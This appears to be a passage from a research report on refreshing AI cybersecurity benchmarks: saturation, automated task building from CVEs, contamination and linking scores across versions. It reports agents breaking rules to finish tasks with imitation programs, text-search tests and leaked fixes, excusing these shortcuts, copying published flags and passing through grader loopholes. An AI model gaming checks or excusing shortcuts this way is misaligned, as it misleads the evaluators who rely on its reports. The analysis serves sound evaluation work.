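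The White House met the deadline. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that participation is voluntary and that officials were discussing the next steps. The benchmarks and thresholds are classified, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). The framework containing them isn't classified, but in August the White House would not publish it or say who had seen it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

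Keeping tests secret makes it harder for developers to train on the answers, but it doesn't stop models from becoming good enough to solve every task. Akhtar and colleagues found that keeping test data private made little difference to saturation, though only four of their 60 benchmarks were private. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the tests still work. GPT-6 Astra came out the month after the deadline, and the public can't tell whether the government's tests are still hard enough to measure improvement in its successor.

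### The minimum that a saturated test still shows

A perfect score arguably remains informative because it shows a minimum level of ability. In April, for example, AISI concluded that Mythos Preview was "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended networks once it had access. That is enough for many purposes. A company with a weakly defended network doesn't need to know which of two models is better at breaking into it. After the Zero Energy results, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their defences, and they had no reason to wait just because the results didn't show a difference between the two Astra models.

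The reply is right as long as the test was sound. If a model looked up a puzzle's solutions, its perfect score doesn't show that it could have solved the puzzle alone. The router error similarly weakens the minimum that Zero Energy shows.

When models solve every task in a test, their scores show only the minimum they can do. Such scores can't support a claim that a model is safe to release because it lacks some ability. That claim needs evidence of an upper limit on the model's ability, and the best evidence is repeated failure on tasks that require the ability, even with generous budgets and good tools. A test that models fully solve contains no such failures, so new tests have to provide this evidence.

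Saturated tests are most useful for weaker models. Akhtar and colleagues define saturation relative to the best models of the time, so a test they all score 100% on may still separate small, cheap or openly downloadable models. If a model that anyone can download completes The Last Ones, defenders will learn that the ability has spread beyond a few companies' controlled services, even though the range is no longer much use for assessing the best models.

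## Building new tasks from newly disclosed vulnerabilities

New tasks are at least a partial remedy for most kinds of staleness. If a flaw became public last month, models with earlier cutoffs can't have been trained on reports of it, and many people probably still run the affected software. The main obstacle is the work of building the tasks. For *BountyBench* (2025), Zhang, Ji and colleagues recreated 40 flaws for which organisations had paid outside researchers between $10 and $30,485. They had to install each program, fill its databases and turn an often incomplete report into a working attack. They also had to check or write the patch and add tests to confirm that the program still worked.

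Luo and colleagues report that experts spend 5 to 24 hours preparing a task from a single CVE. CVE-Factory, the system they used to create LiveCVEBench, does it with AI agents in 48 minutes on average.

### The six stages of CVE-Factory

CVE-Factory divides the work into six stages, each with its own agent. A central program, the orchestrator, runs checks between stages and returns faulty files to the agent that wrote them. On a sample of 31 CVEs, the full system succeeded on 90.3%, while a single Claude Code agent completed none. Merging the first three stages lowered the success rate to 71.0%, and merging the last three lowered it to 58.1%.

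The first agent collects information, starting from the CVE entry. For the WordPress plugin flaw mentioned earlier (CVE-2025-10686), the entry is a short description with version numbers and a link to a published attack. The agent searches the web for details and writes a shared summary and four documents for later agents. If the program is proprietary or its source code has disappeared, the agent should stop the process. Simplifying the program at this stage is a serious error. For CVE-2025-5895, the agent selected a single file because the repository was complex, and the later agents inherited that decision.

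The second agent uses these notes to write the task, a reference repair and two sets of tests. In the plugin example, the task is a bug report in which a user complains that changing a "layout" setting makes the website look for files outside its templates folder. One set of tests checks that the program works normally, and the other attempts the attack. The agent may mistakenly write a test that only searches the source code for certain text. Such a test may accept a repair that doesn't stop the attack, or reject a good repair that uses different code.

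The third agent builds the environment from the technical notes. It can't see the tests or the reference repair, which makes it harder for the agent to fake the expected results. It outputs instructions for building one or more containers. It might replace the real program with imitation software, or leave the fix where the agent being tested can find it.

The fourth stage confirms that the flaw can be triggered. The orchestrator runs both sets of tests on the unrepaired program. The attack test must fail, which means the attack worked, and the normal-function test must pass. If either result is wrong, an agent has up to three attempts to correct the environment. Imitation software can also pass this check if the agents have written the flaw into it.

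In the fifth stage, the orchestrator applies the reference repair and reruns the tests. Both sets must now pass. If they don't, another agent adjusts the repair or the tests. A bad repair can still pass, for example by installing a newer version of the program instead of correcting the vulnerable code.

The last agent checks the complete package for imitation software, tests that only search text, and leaked fixes. But it also reads the earlier agents' explanations and sometimes accepts their excuses. In one case it defended a shortcut by saying that building the full Janssen project "would be very complex".

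### Comparison with expert-built tasks

Luo and colleagues used CVE-Factory to rebuild 215 tasks from PatchEval, a benchmark that security experts had prepared by hand. They then ran each version's tests on the other version's repairs. CVE-Factory's repairs passed the experts' tests 95% of the time. The experts' repairs passed CVE-Factory's tests 96% of the time, after the team excluded cases where those tests were stricter than the experts' own.

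Some of the stricter tests were improvements. For CVE-2021-21384, a flaw in a library that makes text safe to use in system commands, the expert patch corrected only the Unix code, while CVE-Factory also tested and repaired the Windows code. An AI judge rated 74% of CVE-Factory's tests as equal to or better than the experts' tests.

The reported speeds for CVE-Factory don't quite agree. Luo and colleagues write that 20 parallel workers rebuilt all 215 tasks in under five hours, but at the reported 48 minutes per task, this would take about 8.6 hours. CVE-Factory would be far faster than experts at either speed.

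### What the 66.2% success rate counts

The vulnerabilities in PatchEval are older and come from only three programming languages, so the team also ran CVE-Factory on the 554 recent CVEs described earlier. It reported 499 successes. Human reviewers then checked whether each task used the real program, carried out a real attack and had a valid fix. They rejected 187 tasks, leaving 312.

Luo and colleagues give the verified success rate as 66.2%, but 312 out of 554 is only 56.3%. They say that the rate excludes "objectively irreproducible cases" but don't list them. Their introduction gives the number of CVEs as 454, which would make the rate 68.7%. They most likely divided 312 by 471.

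| Candidates counted | Calculation | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| All | 312/554 | 56.3% |
| All except 42 with inaccessible source code | 312/512 | 60.9% |
| Also excluding 35 failures of the team's test-reading script and 6 outside failures, such as network timeouts | 312/471 | 66.2% |
| Only the successes that CVE-Factory reported | 312/499 | 62.5% |

Excluding deleted or paywalled software is reasonable when measuring how well the agents work. Excluding the 35 script failures is more generous, because the script is part of the system. The most useful figure for someone planning a refresh is 56.3%, because every candidate takes time to process.

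### Imitation programs in unattended updates

Of the tasks that CVE-Factory reported as successes, 37.5% were actually failures. The most common fault was the imitation software mentioned earlier, which accounted for 94 of the 187 rejected tasks. Another 51 had tests that only searched text, and 24 leaked the fix.

Repairing an imitation doesn't show that an agent can repair the real program. The imitation is probably smaller and simpler, so it may be easier to fix. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent repairs 40% of sound tasks and 80% of faulty ones. If 37.5% of the tasks are faulty, it scores 0.625 × 40% + 0.375 × 80% = 55%. An unattended refresh could then raise its score from 40% to 55% even though every CVE was new. Faulty tests could also lower scores by rejecting correct repairs.

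Luo and colleagues told all the agents to avoid imitations and text-search tests. They think the agents broke these rules to finish the task when a faithful copy was hard to build. Once one agent justified a shortcut, later agents tended to accept it.

A separate AI judge may catch more of these faults. The first version still wrongly approved 16 of 70 cases, mainly because it accepted the builders' excuses. The team then gave it examples and ten categories of fault, and told it to ignore the excuses. The revised judge agreed with human reviewers on all 500 follow-up CVEs. If those cases were representative and separate from the ones used to improve the judge, its true error rate is probably below 1%. Until someone repeats this result on later CVEs, people should still check at least a sample of each new batch.

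Even valid tasks could favour models trained on tasks in the same format from the same system. Luo and colleagues used CVE-Factory to build more than 1,000 training environments, then fine-tuned the open-weight model Qwen3-32B on recordings of Claude Opus 4.5 working in them. Qwen's score on LiveCVEBench rose from 5.3% to 35.8%, although the additional CVEs they sampled for training didn't overlap with the test sets. Its score also rose from 12.5% to 28.8% on Terminal-Bench, which mostly tests computer tasks other than security, so at least some of the improvement was general. The larger gain on LiveCVEBench may reflect better security skills, familiarity with the format, or both.

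### SEC-bench and its crash detector

*SEC-bench* (2025), by Lee, Zhang and colleagues, also uses AI agents to build tasks, but verifies them with sanitizers, the built-in memory checks described earlier. A builder agent compiles the program, an exploiter finds or writes an input that crashes it, and a fixer prepares a patch. The sanitizer must report the expected error before the patch and no error after it, so agents can't pass with a test that searches the source code for text.

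The team began with 38,201 vulnerability records and narrowed them down to 898 candidates in C and C++ programs. The agents verified 200 of these, or 22.3%. The builder succeeded on 81.7% of its attempts, the exploiter on 39.4% and the fixer on 69.2%. Since each agent works only on tasks that passed the previous step, the overall rate is the product of the three:

0.817 × 0.394 × 0.692 ≈ 0.22

The exploiter had the most trouble because many bug reports contain no working input, or an incorrect one. The reported cost is $0.87 per instance. If this is the average per attempt, each verified task cost about $3.90.

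SEC-bench and CVE-Factory worked on different kinds of software, so SEC-bench's lower success rate doesn't show that its agents are worse. SEC-bench's method covers only flaws that a memory sanitizer can detect, which rules out most web flaws. Two researchers still had to remove patches disclosed in bug reports and inspect the agents' own patches. An automated check then found 17 more tasks that needed correction.

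Sanitizers are good at confirming memory flaws but less reliable for checking repairs. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol passed 97.3% of the tasks in a 300-task version of SEC-bench, but some of its patches only stopped the crash. For example, a compiler bug in mruby, a version of the Ruby programming language, later causes a crash elsewhere. The agent added a check where the crash occurred but didn't fix the compiler, so similar inputs could still trigger the bug. New tasks would have the same weakness if they used the same grader.

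### LiveCVEBench since its release

Luo and colleagues describe LiveCVEBench as continuously updated, but there is little sign that they have added tasks. HIT-SCIR-LACG and Kuaishou Technology promise regular additions on the benchmark's site, *LiveCVEBench*, but the timeline on its leaderboard ends on 31 December 2025. Two papers from September and November 2026 list the benchmark with 190 tasks, the same number as in the original release. These papers may just repeat the number from the original paper, so the match is weak evidence. Still, an automated system for building tasks doesn't guarantee regular updates.

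*N-Day-Bench*, which mufeedvh (2026) posted on Hacker News, follows a monthly schedule and takes its cases from GitHub's security advisories. AI Beat (2026) reports that an April run had 47 cases and warns that scores from a single run can change significantly. For a model that solves half of 47 cases, the 95% margin of error is about 14 percentage points.

Readers who looked at individual *N-Day-Bench* results also found grading errors. In one case, neither GPT-5.4 nor Claude Opus 4.6 could find the file named in the instructions, but the grader failed GPT-5.4 and rated Opus "excellent". In another, GLM 5.1 scored 93 even though it wrongly claimed that a check was missing from a program's code. These few examples don't establish an error rate, but they show why new cases also need a reliable grader.

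### Competitions with new challenges

Hacking competitions supply new tasks that benchmark builders don't have to write. *CTFusion* (2026), by Lee, Bae and Yun, counts 192 online capture-the-flag competitions between January and August 2025, an average of 24 a month. The researchers entered agents in five of them while the competitions were running. Each had 16 to 55 challenges.

CTFusion gives all the agents one team account, because entering each agent as a separate team would have distorted the competition's rankings. It tracks each agent's progress separately, so a challenge that one agent has solved still appears unsolved to the others. It sends only the first correct flag for each challenge to the competition's server.

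The agents solved 6.3% of the live challenges and 14.4% of those in an older benchmark, NYU CTF Bench. Exposure to old solutions may explain part of the difference. With web search, one agent's success rate on the old challenges rose from 12.6% to 24.1%, and the transcripts showed it copying published flags. The live challenges may also have been harder.

The main weakness of competitions as benchmarks is that their difficulty varies, so a lower score in one month than in another doesn't mean that the agent has become worse. Players also publish solutions afterwards, so each challenge is new only once. A competition written specially for AI systems gives the organisers more control but requires more work. The US government's AI Cyber Challenge used 63 flaws written by hand, an approach that Shen and colleagues consider too expensive to use widely.

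### Private tasks

Builders can make new tasks last longer by keeping them private. *CWE-bench* (2026), by Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, has 250 tasks in which an agent must find and repair flaws without being told what or where they are. The team published 100 tasks and kept 150 private. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.2% on the public tasks and 67.0% on the private ones.

Across 11 agents, the public and private scores differed by 2.7 points on average. Some agents did better on the public tasks and others on the private ones, as expected when both sets are new. The comparison will be more useful in later years. If newer models score much higher on the public tasks than on the private ones, while older models still score about the same on both, the published answers have probably helped the newer models. However, with sets of 100 and 150 tasks, chance can easily produce a gap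 of several points, so this method would miss a small effect.

Outsiders can't check private tasks for faults, just as they can't check the US government's classified tests. Testing a hosted model on private tasks also exposes them to the model's developer, because the code and instructions pass through its servers, and benchmark builders have to rely on the developer not to train on them. Even a private set eventually needs new tasks, because the old ones become less representative as software changes.

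### Live systems and bug bounties

The most current test uses software that people are running now. Bug-bounty programmes already invite outsiders to look for flaws in such software and pay them for valid reports. Lee, Bae and Yun report that in 2025 an AI system from the security company XBOW reached the top of the US leaderboard on HackerOne, a large bug-bounty platform.

A leaderboard position is hard to interpret as a benchmark score because it depends on which companies the participant chose to test and how much time and money the participant spent, as well as on skill. The test is also hard to repeat, because the company fixes the flaw once it has accepted the report, so a later agent faces a different system. An agent's mistakes can also do real damage, such as deleting customer data.

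BountyBench avoids these dangers by testing agents on copies of old versions. In its example, an old version of Lunary, a platform for AI developers, lets one user delete another user's project. The agent attacks a copy with invented users, and the grader checks whether the project is gone. This makes the test safe and repeatable, but the copy starts going out of date as soon as the builders make it. Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest combining a stable set of tasks, for comparisons over time, with a live set from recent CVEs and competitions.

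### Flaws inserted into real programs

Benchmark builders can insert flaws instead of waiting for someone to discover them. CWE-bench adds new flaws to real open-source projects that each have a known CVE. The grader rejects the published fix for the old CVE, so an agent can't pass by remembering it. Inserting flaws also lets builders choose which weaknesses to cover. CWE-bench's 250 tasks span 185 types of weakness, compared with 74 in LiveCVEBench.

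PatchBench moves old flaws into newer versions of the same programs and alters the surrounding code, so that an agent can't reuse the old patch word for word. It selects flaws whose cause lies outside the functions listed in the crash report, and tests repairs with many inputs besides the one that caused the original crash. The three best agents stopped the original crash in more than 97% of the 213 tasks but fully repaired the flaw in only about half. Checking only for the original crash would have inflated the success rate by an average factor of 1.83 across 11 agents.

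This result shows how much a grader can matter, but not whether moving the flaws made the tasks harder. Testing that would require running the same agents with the same grader on the original and altered versions.

The main weakness of inserted flaws is that they may not resemble the mistakes programmers make. A model that knows the original code might also notice what the builders changed. Moving real flaws into the code is more realistic, but they remain old kinds of flaw. Inserting flaws reliably also still takes human work. Shen and colleagues inspected every reference patch by hand and threw out tasks in which the developers' fix hadn't removed the cause of the flaw.

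### Agents that write tasks for other agents

AI systems can also write the vulnerable program itself. *SecProbe* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses five agents for this. One researches a type of weakness, a second designs a program that could contain it, a third plans attacks and tests, a fourth writes the program, and a fifth reviews it. The team, which is not the one behind CVE-Factory, used this system to make 353 repair tasks covering 151 types of weakness. The best combination of model and harness succeeded on 28.33% of them.

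A fixed program, not the reviewing agent, decides whether to accept a task. The reference solution must score 100 out of 100, and the vulnerable version must score between 15 and 75 while still working normally. The builders also damage the reference solution in specified ways, and each damaged version must score 80 or less. The program then rebuilds the task in a clean container and grades it again. If anything fails, the agents have up to ten rounds to correct it, but they may not weaken the tests.

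SecProbe also chooses tasks according to earlier results. If the existing tasks are too easy or too hard to distinguish the agents being tested, it selects more suitable ones or writes new ones. Its estimates of ability were similar to those of simpler methods, but agents had to solve up to 29.5% fewer tasks. AutoDojo, described earlier, applies a similar idea to prompt injections.

Tasks written by models may reflect those models' habits. Abdelnabi and colleagues warn of circularity if the generating agent and the tested agent share biases. Both might overlook the same kind of flaw, and then no task would test for it. SecProbe's strict checks ensure a task works as designed, but they can't show that its program resembles real software. Using several models to write the tasks would reduce the problem but not remove it.

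### How many CVEs a monthly refresh needs

Suppose a model comes out L months after its knowledge cutoff, and builders need d months to turn a disclosed flaw into a finished task. On the day of release, the finished tasks from after the cutoff cover L − d months of disclosures. If a share y of the CVEs that builders process become sound tasks, and testers need N new tasks, the builders must process

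c = N / [y × (L − d)]

CVEs each month.

If the gap between cutoff and release is four months and each task takes one month to build, the usable period is three months. CVE-Factory turned 312 of 554 CVEs into tasks, a yield of 0.56. At that yield, builders must process about 60 CVEs a month to have 100 new tasks (100/(0.56 × 3)). The table gives the monthly number for other goals and periods.

| New tasks needed | One usable month | Two usable months | Three usable months |
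|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 178 | 89 | 59 |
| 190 (the size of LiveCVEBench) | 337 | 169 | 112 |
| 1,000 | 1,776 | 888 | 592 |

As calculated earlier, about 100 tasks on each side of the cutoff are usually enough to detect a 20-point gap in scores, while a 6-point gap takes about 1,000. Refreshing a benchmark with 60 CVEs a month is therefore enough to detect serious contamination but not a small effect.

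Luo and colleagues processed 554 candidates from eight months of disclosures, or about 69 per month. At their yield, that gives about 39 sound tasks a month and 117 in three months, which would have been enough for the 100-task goal if they had continued at that pace.

At 48 minutes each, 60 CVEs take 48 hours of agent time, which several agents can share. People would also have to check about 54 reported successes. Assuming half an hour per check, that takes 27 hours a month, while experts would need roughly 170 to 810 hours to build the same 34 sound tasks by hand. Checks of difficult programs could take much longer than half an hour.

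Delays matter more than computing time. If building takes two months instead of one, the usable period shrinks to two months and the builders need 89 CVEs a month instead of 59. If building takes as long as the gap between cutoff and release, no new tasks will be ready on release day, however many CVEs the builders process. In *Inside the Advisory Database and what happens when vulnerability volume breaks records* (2026), GitHub reports that many of its advisory reviews were taking several weeks because of the surge in vulnerabilities. Builders who wait for a reviewed advisory lose part of the usable period.

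There seem to be enough newly disclosed flaws to meet the smaller goals. GitHub published 1,560 reviewed advisories in May 2026, up from about 270 a month two years earlier. Processing 60 advisories would use less than 4% of May's total, and processing 592 would use 38%. The larger target could be difficult to meet because many advisories lack enough detail or concern software that is hard to rebuild.

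Total CVE counts are a poor guide to how many new tasks can be built. Epoch AI (2026) notes that Linux developers began assigning their own CVEs in February 2024, then gave them to thousands of bug fixes they had copied into older versions. Such a change in reporting can raise the count sharply without adding many useful tasks.

A narrower benchmark can run out of candidates. SEC-bench turned 22.3% of its candidates into tasks. At that yield, getting 100 tasks from three months of disclosures would take about 150 candidates a month. SEC-bench found only 898 suitable candidates in all the records it searched, enough for about six months. More vulnerabilities are now being disclosed, but the maintainers of a benchmark limited to memory errors in C and C++ would probably have to accept fewer new tasks or insert flaws themselves.

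These calculations assume that the builders date each task by when its answer first became public, not by the date of its CVE entry. They also treat all tasks as equally informative. A new batch could be much easier or harder than the last, which would make its scores hard to compare with earlier ones.

### Publishing only patched flaws

A task that includes a working attack can help real attackers, so LiveCVEBench contains only flaws with official patches. Luo and colleagues also altered the most dangerous attack code to make it harder to misuse, and released the data under a research-only licence. The licence won't stop criminals, so the other two measures matter more.

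Using only patched flaws slows a refresh when a flaw becomes public before its fix. It also makes the tasks less representative, because attackers exploit unpatched flaws too. These drawbacks are reasonable to accept, since a repair benchmark needs a correct fix to check its tests against anyway.

Builders may also find flaws that nobody has reported. Work on *SEC-bench Pro* (2026), a harder successor to SEC-bench, revealed three in the JavaScript engines of Chrome and Firefox. One allowed an escape from a protective sandbox, and Google paid a $20,000 bounty for it. Builders need to report such flaws privately and keep them out of the public benchmark until the developers have fixed them. Software makers took 52 days on average to fix a reported flaw in 2021, according to a finding by Google's Project Zero that Shen and colleagues cite.

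Since many users are slow to install patches, builders can test agents privately at first and publish the attack code later. This gives users longer to update, but outsiders can't check the tasks or reproduce the scores until the code is published.

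## Comparing scores across benchmark versions

Scores from before and after a benchmark refresh are not directly comparable. If last year's model scored 50% on version 1 and this year's model scores 40% on version 2, the new model may be weaker, the new tasks may be harder, or the old model may have known some of the answers to version 1. A reader who overlooks the change of version will probably conclude that the new model is weaker.

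### The versions of CVE-Bench

At least three figures circulated in 2026 as the best result on CVE-Bench, a set of 40 critical flaws in web applications. Bulanek (2026), in *The CVE-Bench Grader Gap*, put the published record at roughly 13%. Steel.dev's leaderboard page, *CVE-Bench*, lists about 47% for OpenAI's o3. OpenAI had reported 90% for GPT-5.3-Codex in February.

The lowest figure is close to the 12.5% in the original paper of March 2025. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *CyberEvolver* that the highest, 90%, comes from version 1.0 and covers only 34 of the 40 tasks. On all 40, GPT-5.3-Codex could have scored anywhere from 76.5% to 91.5%, depending on how it did on the six missing tasks. Fan and colleagues tested their own agents on version 2.1.0 and decided not to compare those results with the 90%.

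They had good reason, because version 1 had serious grading faults. As described earlier, it credited any agent that got the word SLEEP into the database log. In the same audit, Zhu and colleagues found a second fault. One attack goal is to make the web application send a request to a forbidden server, but the grader checked only whether anyone had contacted that server, so agents could pass by contacting it directly over the shared network. The team became suspicious when an agent running GPT-4o, not a very strong model, kept solving a task that should have required it to build a malicious web server.

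*CVE-Bench v2.0*, by Zhu, Kellermann and Kang, describes how version 2.0 closed both gaps. An agent must now extract data from a specific database column, and the forbidden server accepts traffic only from the web application. Success rates fell by up to 32.5% after the first fix and by up to 10% after the second.

These figures are percentage points. The audit rounds the first to 33% and describes it as a reduction "in absolute terms". It doesn't specify this for the 10%, but Fan and colleagues estimate that the best result on that test fell from about 22.5% to 12.5%, whereas a relative fall of 10% would have left it at about 20%.

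According to the release notes, the repairs affected nine tasks and three tasks. Out of 40 tasks, these could lower a score by at most 22.5 and 7.5 points, but the reported falls were 32.5 and 10 points, which equal exactly 13 and 4 tasks. Perhaps the shortcuts worked on more tasks than the notes count, or perhaps the rates cover a different set of tasks. Either way, subtracting 32.5 points from an old score is not a valid correction, because that was the largest fall and an agent that never used the shortcut lost nothing.

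Version 2.0 also fixed three tasks. Two had counted a failed login as a success, and the third had let attackers open the administrator's page without a password. The team adjusted time limits and retry counts, and replaced fixed secrets, which models might memorise, with secrets generated at the start of each run. Version 2.1.0 then changed a success criterion from arbitrary file upload to remote code execution. Putting a file on a server is often a step towards running code there, so the new criterion is probably stricter.

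Even the version number 2.1.0 doesn't fully identify a test. Fan and colleagues found that the grader for the WordPress tasks could record the starting state before WordPress had finished setting up its database, and then count WordPress's own changes as a successful attack. They fixed this in their copy, so another team running the published version 2.1.0 could get higher scores from the same agents.

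Bulanek describes a fault that makes scores too low. The harness records a failed attack whenever the grader crashes, and successful attacks are more likely to crash the grader because they leave the target in disorder. In one task, a single dead process that the system had not yet cleared away was enough to crash it. Bulanek's company sells automated security tests, but anyone can reproduce the crashes without running a model. The company doesn't estimate a corrected score. Fixing the crashes in a future version could raise scores, whereas the repairs in version 2.0 lowered them.

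### What a version number should tell the reader

Inspect Evals is a collection of more than 200 tests for Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK's AI Security Institute. Each test has a version such as 3-A. *Task Versioning* explains that the number goes up when a change could affect a model's result, for example a new prompt, different tasks or a repaired grader. The letter changes when users have to run the test differently, but this doesn't affect scores.

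Inspect Evals' version numbers are more informative than ordinary release numbers because they show whether old scores can still be compared with new ones, but they create a second numbering system. Its copy of CVE-Bench is at version 2-A, which is not the same as CVE-Bench 2.0, so a tester who writes "CVE-Bench, version 2" could mean either. Inspect Evals' *CVEBench* states that the copy branched off from an earlier state of the original, which has changed since.

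Two agent results with the same version number may not be comparable, although Inspect Evals' *Running a Specific Version of an Evaluation Task* treats them as if they are. The Inspect Evals copy of CVE-Bench runs a single vulnerability unless the tester asks for more, and it stops after 50 messages by default, while some of the sample commands allow 100. Two runs of version 2-A can therefore differ in both tasks and message limits.

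### Rerunning old models or keeping the old test

The most direct way to compare two models scored on different versions of a benchmark is to test both on the same version. Inspect Evals' *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* gives an example with illustrative scores on MLE-bench, a test of machine-learning work. GPT-4o scores 90.9% on version 3, and GPT-5 scores 95.5% on version 4, which allows more time per task. Rerunning GPT-4o on version 4 gives 92.0%, which reduces GPT-5's lead from 4.6 points to 3.5. Running GPT-5 on version 3 instead gives 94.0%, a lead of 3.1 points. With standard errors of 4 to 7 points, any of these leads could be due to chance.

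Inspect Evals presents rerunning the old model on the new version and running the new model on the old version as equally good options, but for security benchmarks it's usually better to rerun the old model. A new model tested on the old version may have trained on the answers, and any faults in the old grader will affect its score. Testing an old model on new vulnerabilities avoids both problems. If the old model is still available, the main drawback is the cost of rerunning long agent tasks.

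If only the grader has changed, testers may not need to rerun the agent. In CyberGym, the agent submits a file, so a tester who kept the files can easily grade them again. Regrading is harder in CVE-Bench because the grader inspects a running web application, so the tester would have to replay the whole attack.

Some old scores can't be compared with new ones. In April 2026, Inspect Evals fixed a bug in its copy of CyberGym that had made the grader test the wrong file, and declared all earlier results invalid. No conversion formula could correct those results, because they didn't measure whether the agent's answer worked.

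### Linking two versions through one model

When a tester can't rerun every old model, a model that was tested on both versions can link scores from one to the other. Suppose model B scores 90% on version 1 and 45% on version 2. A newer model, C, was tested only on version 2 and scored 60%. The tester wants to know what C would have scored on version 1.

Adding B's 45-point loss to C's score gives 105%, which is impossible. The usual solution is to work with odds. If p is the success rate, the odds are p/(1 − p), and their natural logarithm is the log-odds. A 90% score has odds of 9 and log-odds of 2.20.

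| | Success rate | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| B on version 1 | 90% | 9.00 | 2.20 |
| B on version 2 | 45% | 0.82 | −0.20 |
| C on version 2 | 60% | 1.50 | 0.41 |
| C on version 1 (estimated) | 94% | 16.50 | 2.80 |

B's log-odds are 2.40 higher on version 1. Adding the same amount to C's 0.41 gives about 2.80, and converting back gives

1/(1 + e^−2.80) ≈ 0.94

C's 60% on version 2 is therefore equivalent to about 94% on version 1.

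The estimate depends heavily on B's score on version 1. Suppose B had read about some of version 1's flaws and would otherwise have scored 75%. Its log-odds would then have been 1.10, the difference between the versions would be 1.30, and C's equivalent score on version 1 would fall to about 85%. If an older model, now retired, had scored 88% on version 1 without contamination, the link based on B's original score would put C ahead of it, and the link based on B's corrected score would put C behind. B's contamination would therefore inflate C's estimated score even though C never took version 1.

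Chance adds more uncertainty. The standard error of a log-odds value from n tasks is about

√(1/[n·p(1 − p)])

With 100 tasks in each version, and treating the three measured scores as independent, the standard error of C's estimate is about 0.44 in log-odds, which gives a 95% interval of 87% to 98% on version 1. Testers can narrow the interval by using several linking models, which also lets them check whether one model's scores changed unusually. If B's log-odds fall by 2.4 between versions and those of three other models fall by about 1.3, B's first score is worth rechecking.

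A link also fails when a model scores 0% or 100%, because the log-odds are infinite. GPT-6 Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench therefore can't link that test to OpenAI's newer V8 flaws. GPT-5.6 Sol scored below 100% on both, but the two tests used different scoring rules, so the estimated difference in task difficulty would include the effect of the rule change.

### Item response theory

The calculation above treats each version as though all its tasks were equally hard. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, estimates the difficulty of each task and the ability of each model together. Its simplest formula is

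P = 1/(1 + e^−(θ − d))

Here P is the probability that the model solves the task, θ is the model's ability and d is the task's difficulty. When ability equals difficulty, the model succeeds half the time. In log-odds, the formula is

ln[P/(1 − P)] = θ − d

A common extension multiplies θ − d by a task-specific number that measures how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. AISI's time-horizon curve has a similar form, with task length in place of difficulty.

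A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best explain the whole table of passes and failures. A model can skip some tasks and still get an ability estimate, because the method accounts for the difficulty of the tasks it attempted. But the scale has no natural zero, because adding 1 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged. So if two versions share no tasks or models, the method can't determine which is harder.

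Estimating each task's difficulty matters when difficulties vary widely. If every task in a version has difficulty 0, a model whose ability rises from 0 to 1 goes from 50% to 73%. If half the tasks are at −3 and half at +3, the same improvement raises the score from 50% to only 55%, because the model already solved nearly all the easy tasks and still fails most of the hard ones. Linking the versions by overall scores alone would make this look like a much smaller gain in ability.

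In its report AI 800-3, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tried a related approach. It analyzed the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks using generalized linear mixed models, which can also estimate the difficulty of each question. In many cases, NIST could measure the uncertainty of the scores more precisely than with current techniques. However, the benchmarks consisted of questions rather than agent tasks. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index applies the same idea to whole benchmarks. It assigns a difficulty to each benchmark and an ability to each model, so models tested on different benchmarks can be compared on one scale.

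Security benchmarks are harder to fit because they have few tasks and few models take them. If five models try a task and all fail, we can tell that it's hard but not how hard. The basic formula also assumes a single ability. If version 2 adds many flaws in AI tools and one model is especially good at those, no single shift in difficulty will be right for every model.

The method also does not detect memorised answers. A model that was trained on the solutions appears more able, or, if many models were trained on them, the tasks appear easier.

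### Why anchor tasks leak first

Anchor tasks are tasks that benchmark builders keep unchanged from one version to the next. They let testers link the versions even when no model has taken both in full. If an old model and a new one have both attempted 40 anchor tasks, testers can compare the two models on those tasks, then use the new model's results to judge how hard the new tasks are.

The anchor tasks, carried over from version 1, are the oldest in the new version, so people have had the most time to publish solutions to them. Newer models may have been trained on those solutions. Older models were scored on the anchors before most of this happened, so any exposure favors the newer models in the comparison.

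Suppose model C would solve 60% of the anchors without prior exposure to them and also solves 60% of the new tasks, so the two groups are equally hard for it. If exposure raises C's anchor score to 80%, its log-odds on the anchors rise from 0.41 to 1.39, and the new tasks appear harder than the anchors by about 1 unit. Linking the versions then converts C's 60% on the new tasks to 80% on the old scale, so exposure to a few old tasks inflates C's credit for all the new ones.

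Testers can catch some leaks by checking each anchor separately. If one anchor suddenly becomes easy for recent models while the others don't, testers can drop it from the link between versions. This won't work if most anchors leak at about the same rate, because the scale is based on them. Rerunning an old model on the new tasks would expose the problem, since its results there don't depend on the anchors.

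Rotation limits how long each anchor stays in use. Version 1 might contain task groups A, B and C, version 2 groups B, C and D, and version 3 groups C, D and E. Neighbouring versions share two groups, and no group appears in more than three versions. Builders can publish a group when they retire it, which lets outsiders check the tasks without revealing any in the current version.

With rotation, versions 1 and 5 share no tasks, so a comparison between them passes through four links. If each link has an independent standard error of 0.2 in log-odds, the standard error after four is 0.2 × √4 = 0.4. For a score near 50%, the margin of error grows from about 10 percentage points after one link to 19 after four. Errors from leaked anchors build up faster than random errors because they all favor the newer models. If leaks make each link overstate those models by 0.1 in log-odds, the total reaches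 0.4 after four links, and adding more tasks won't reduce it. Rotation therefore works best if the builders also keep the current anchors private.

NIST has started a similar programme for AI in general. It tests models on data their developers have not seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. The agency warned against drawing strong conclusions from early results, because the first phase has few datasets.

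### A stable core and a live set

Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest combining a stable core with a live set, which would include flaws in language models themselves. The core stays the same for years, so its scores need no links between versions. The live set could follow the price-index approach described earlier, and the core could keep its old mix.

Testers would need to report the core and live scores separately. In a combined score, an unusually hard month of new vulnerabilities would look like a decline in the model. Separate scores also help testers diagnose changes in results. If a new model gains 15 points on the core and nothing on the live set, the core may have leaked, or the latest live tasks may be harder. Rerunning one older model on the same live tasks would help distinguish these explanations, so the hybrid reduces the number of reruns but doesn't eliminate them.

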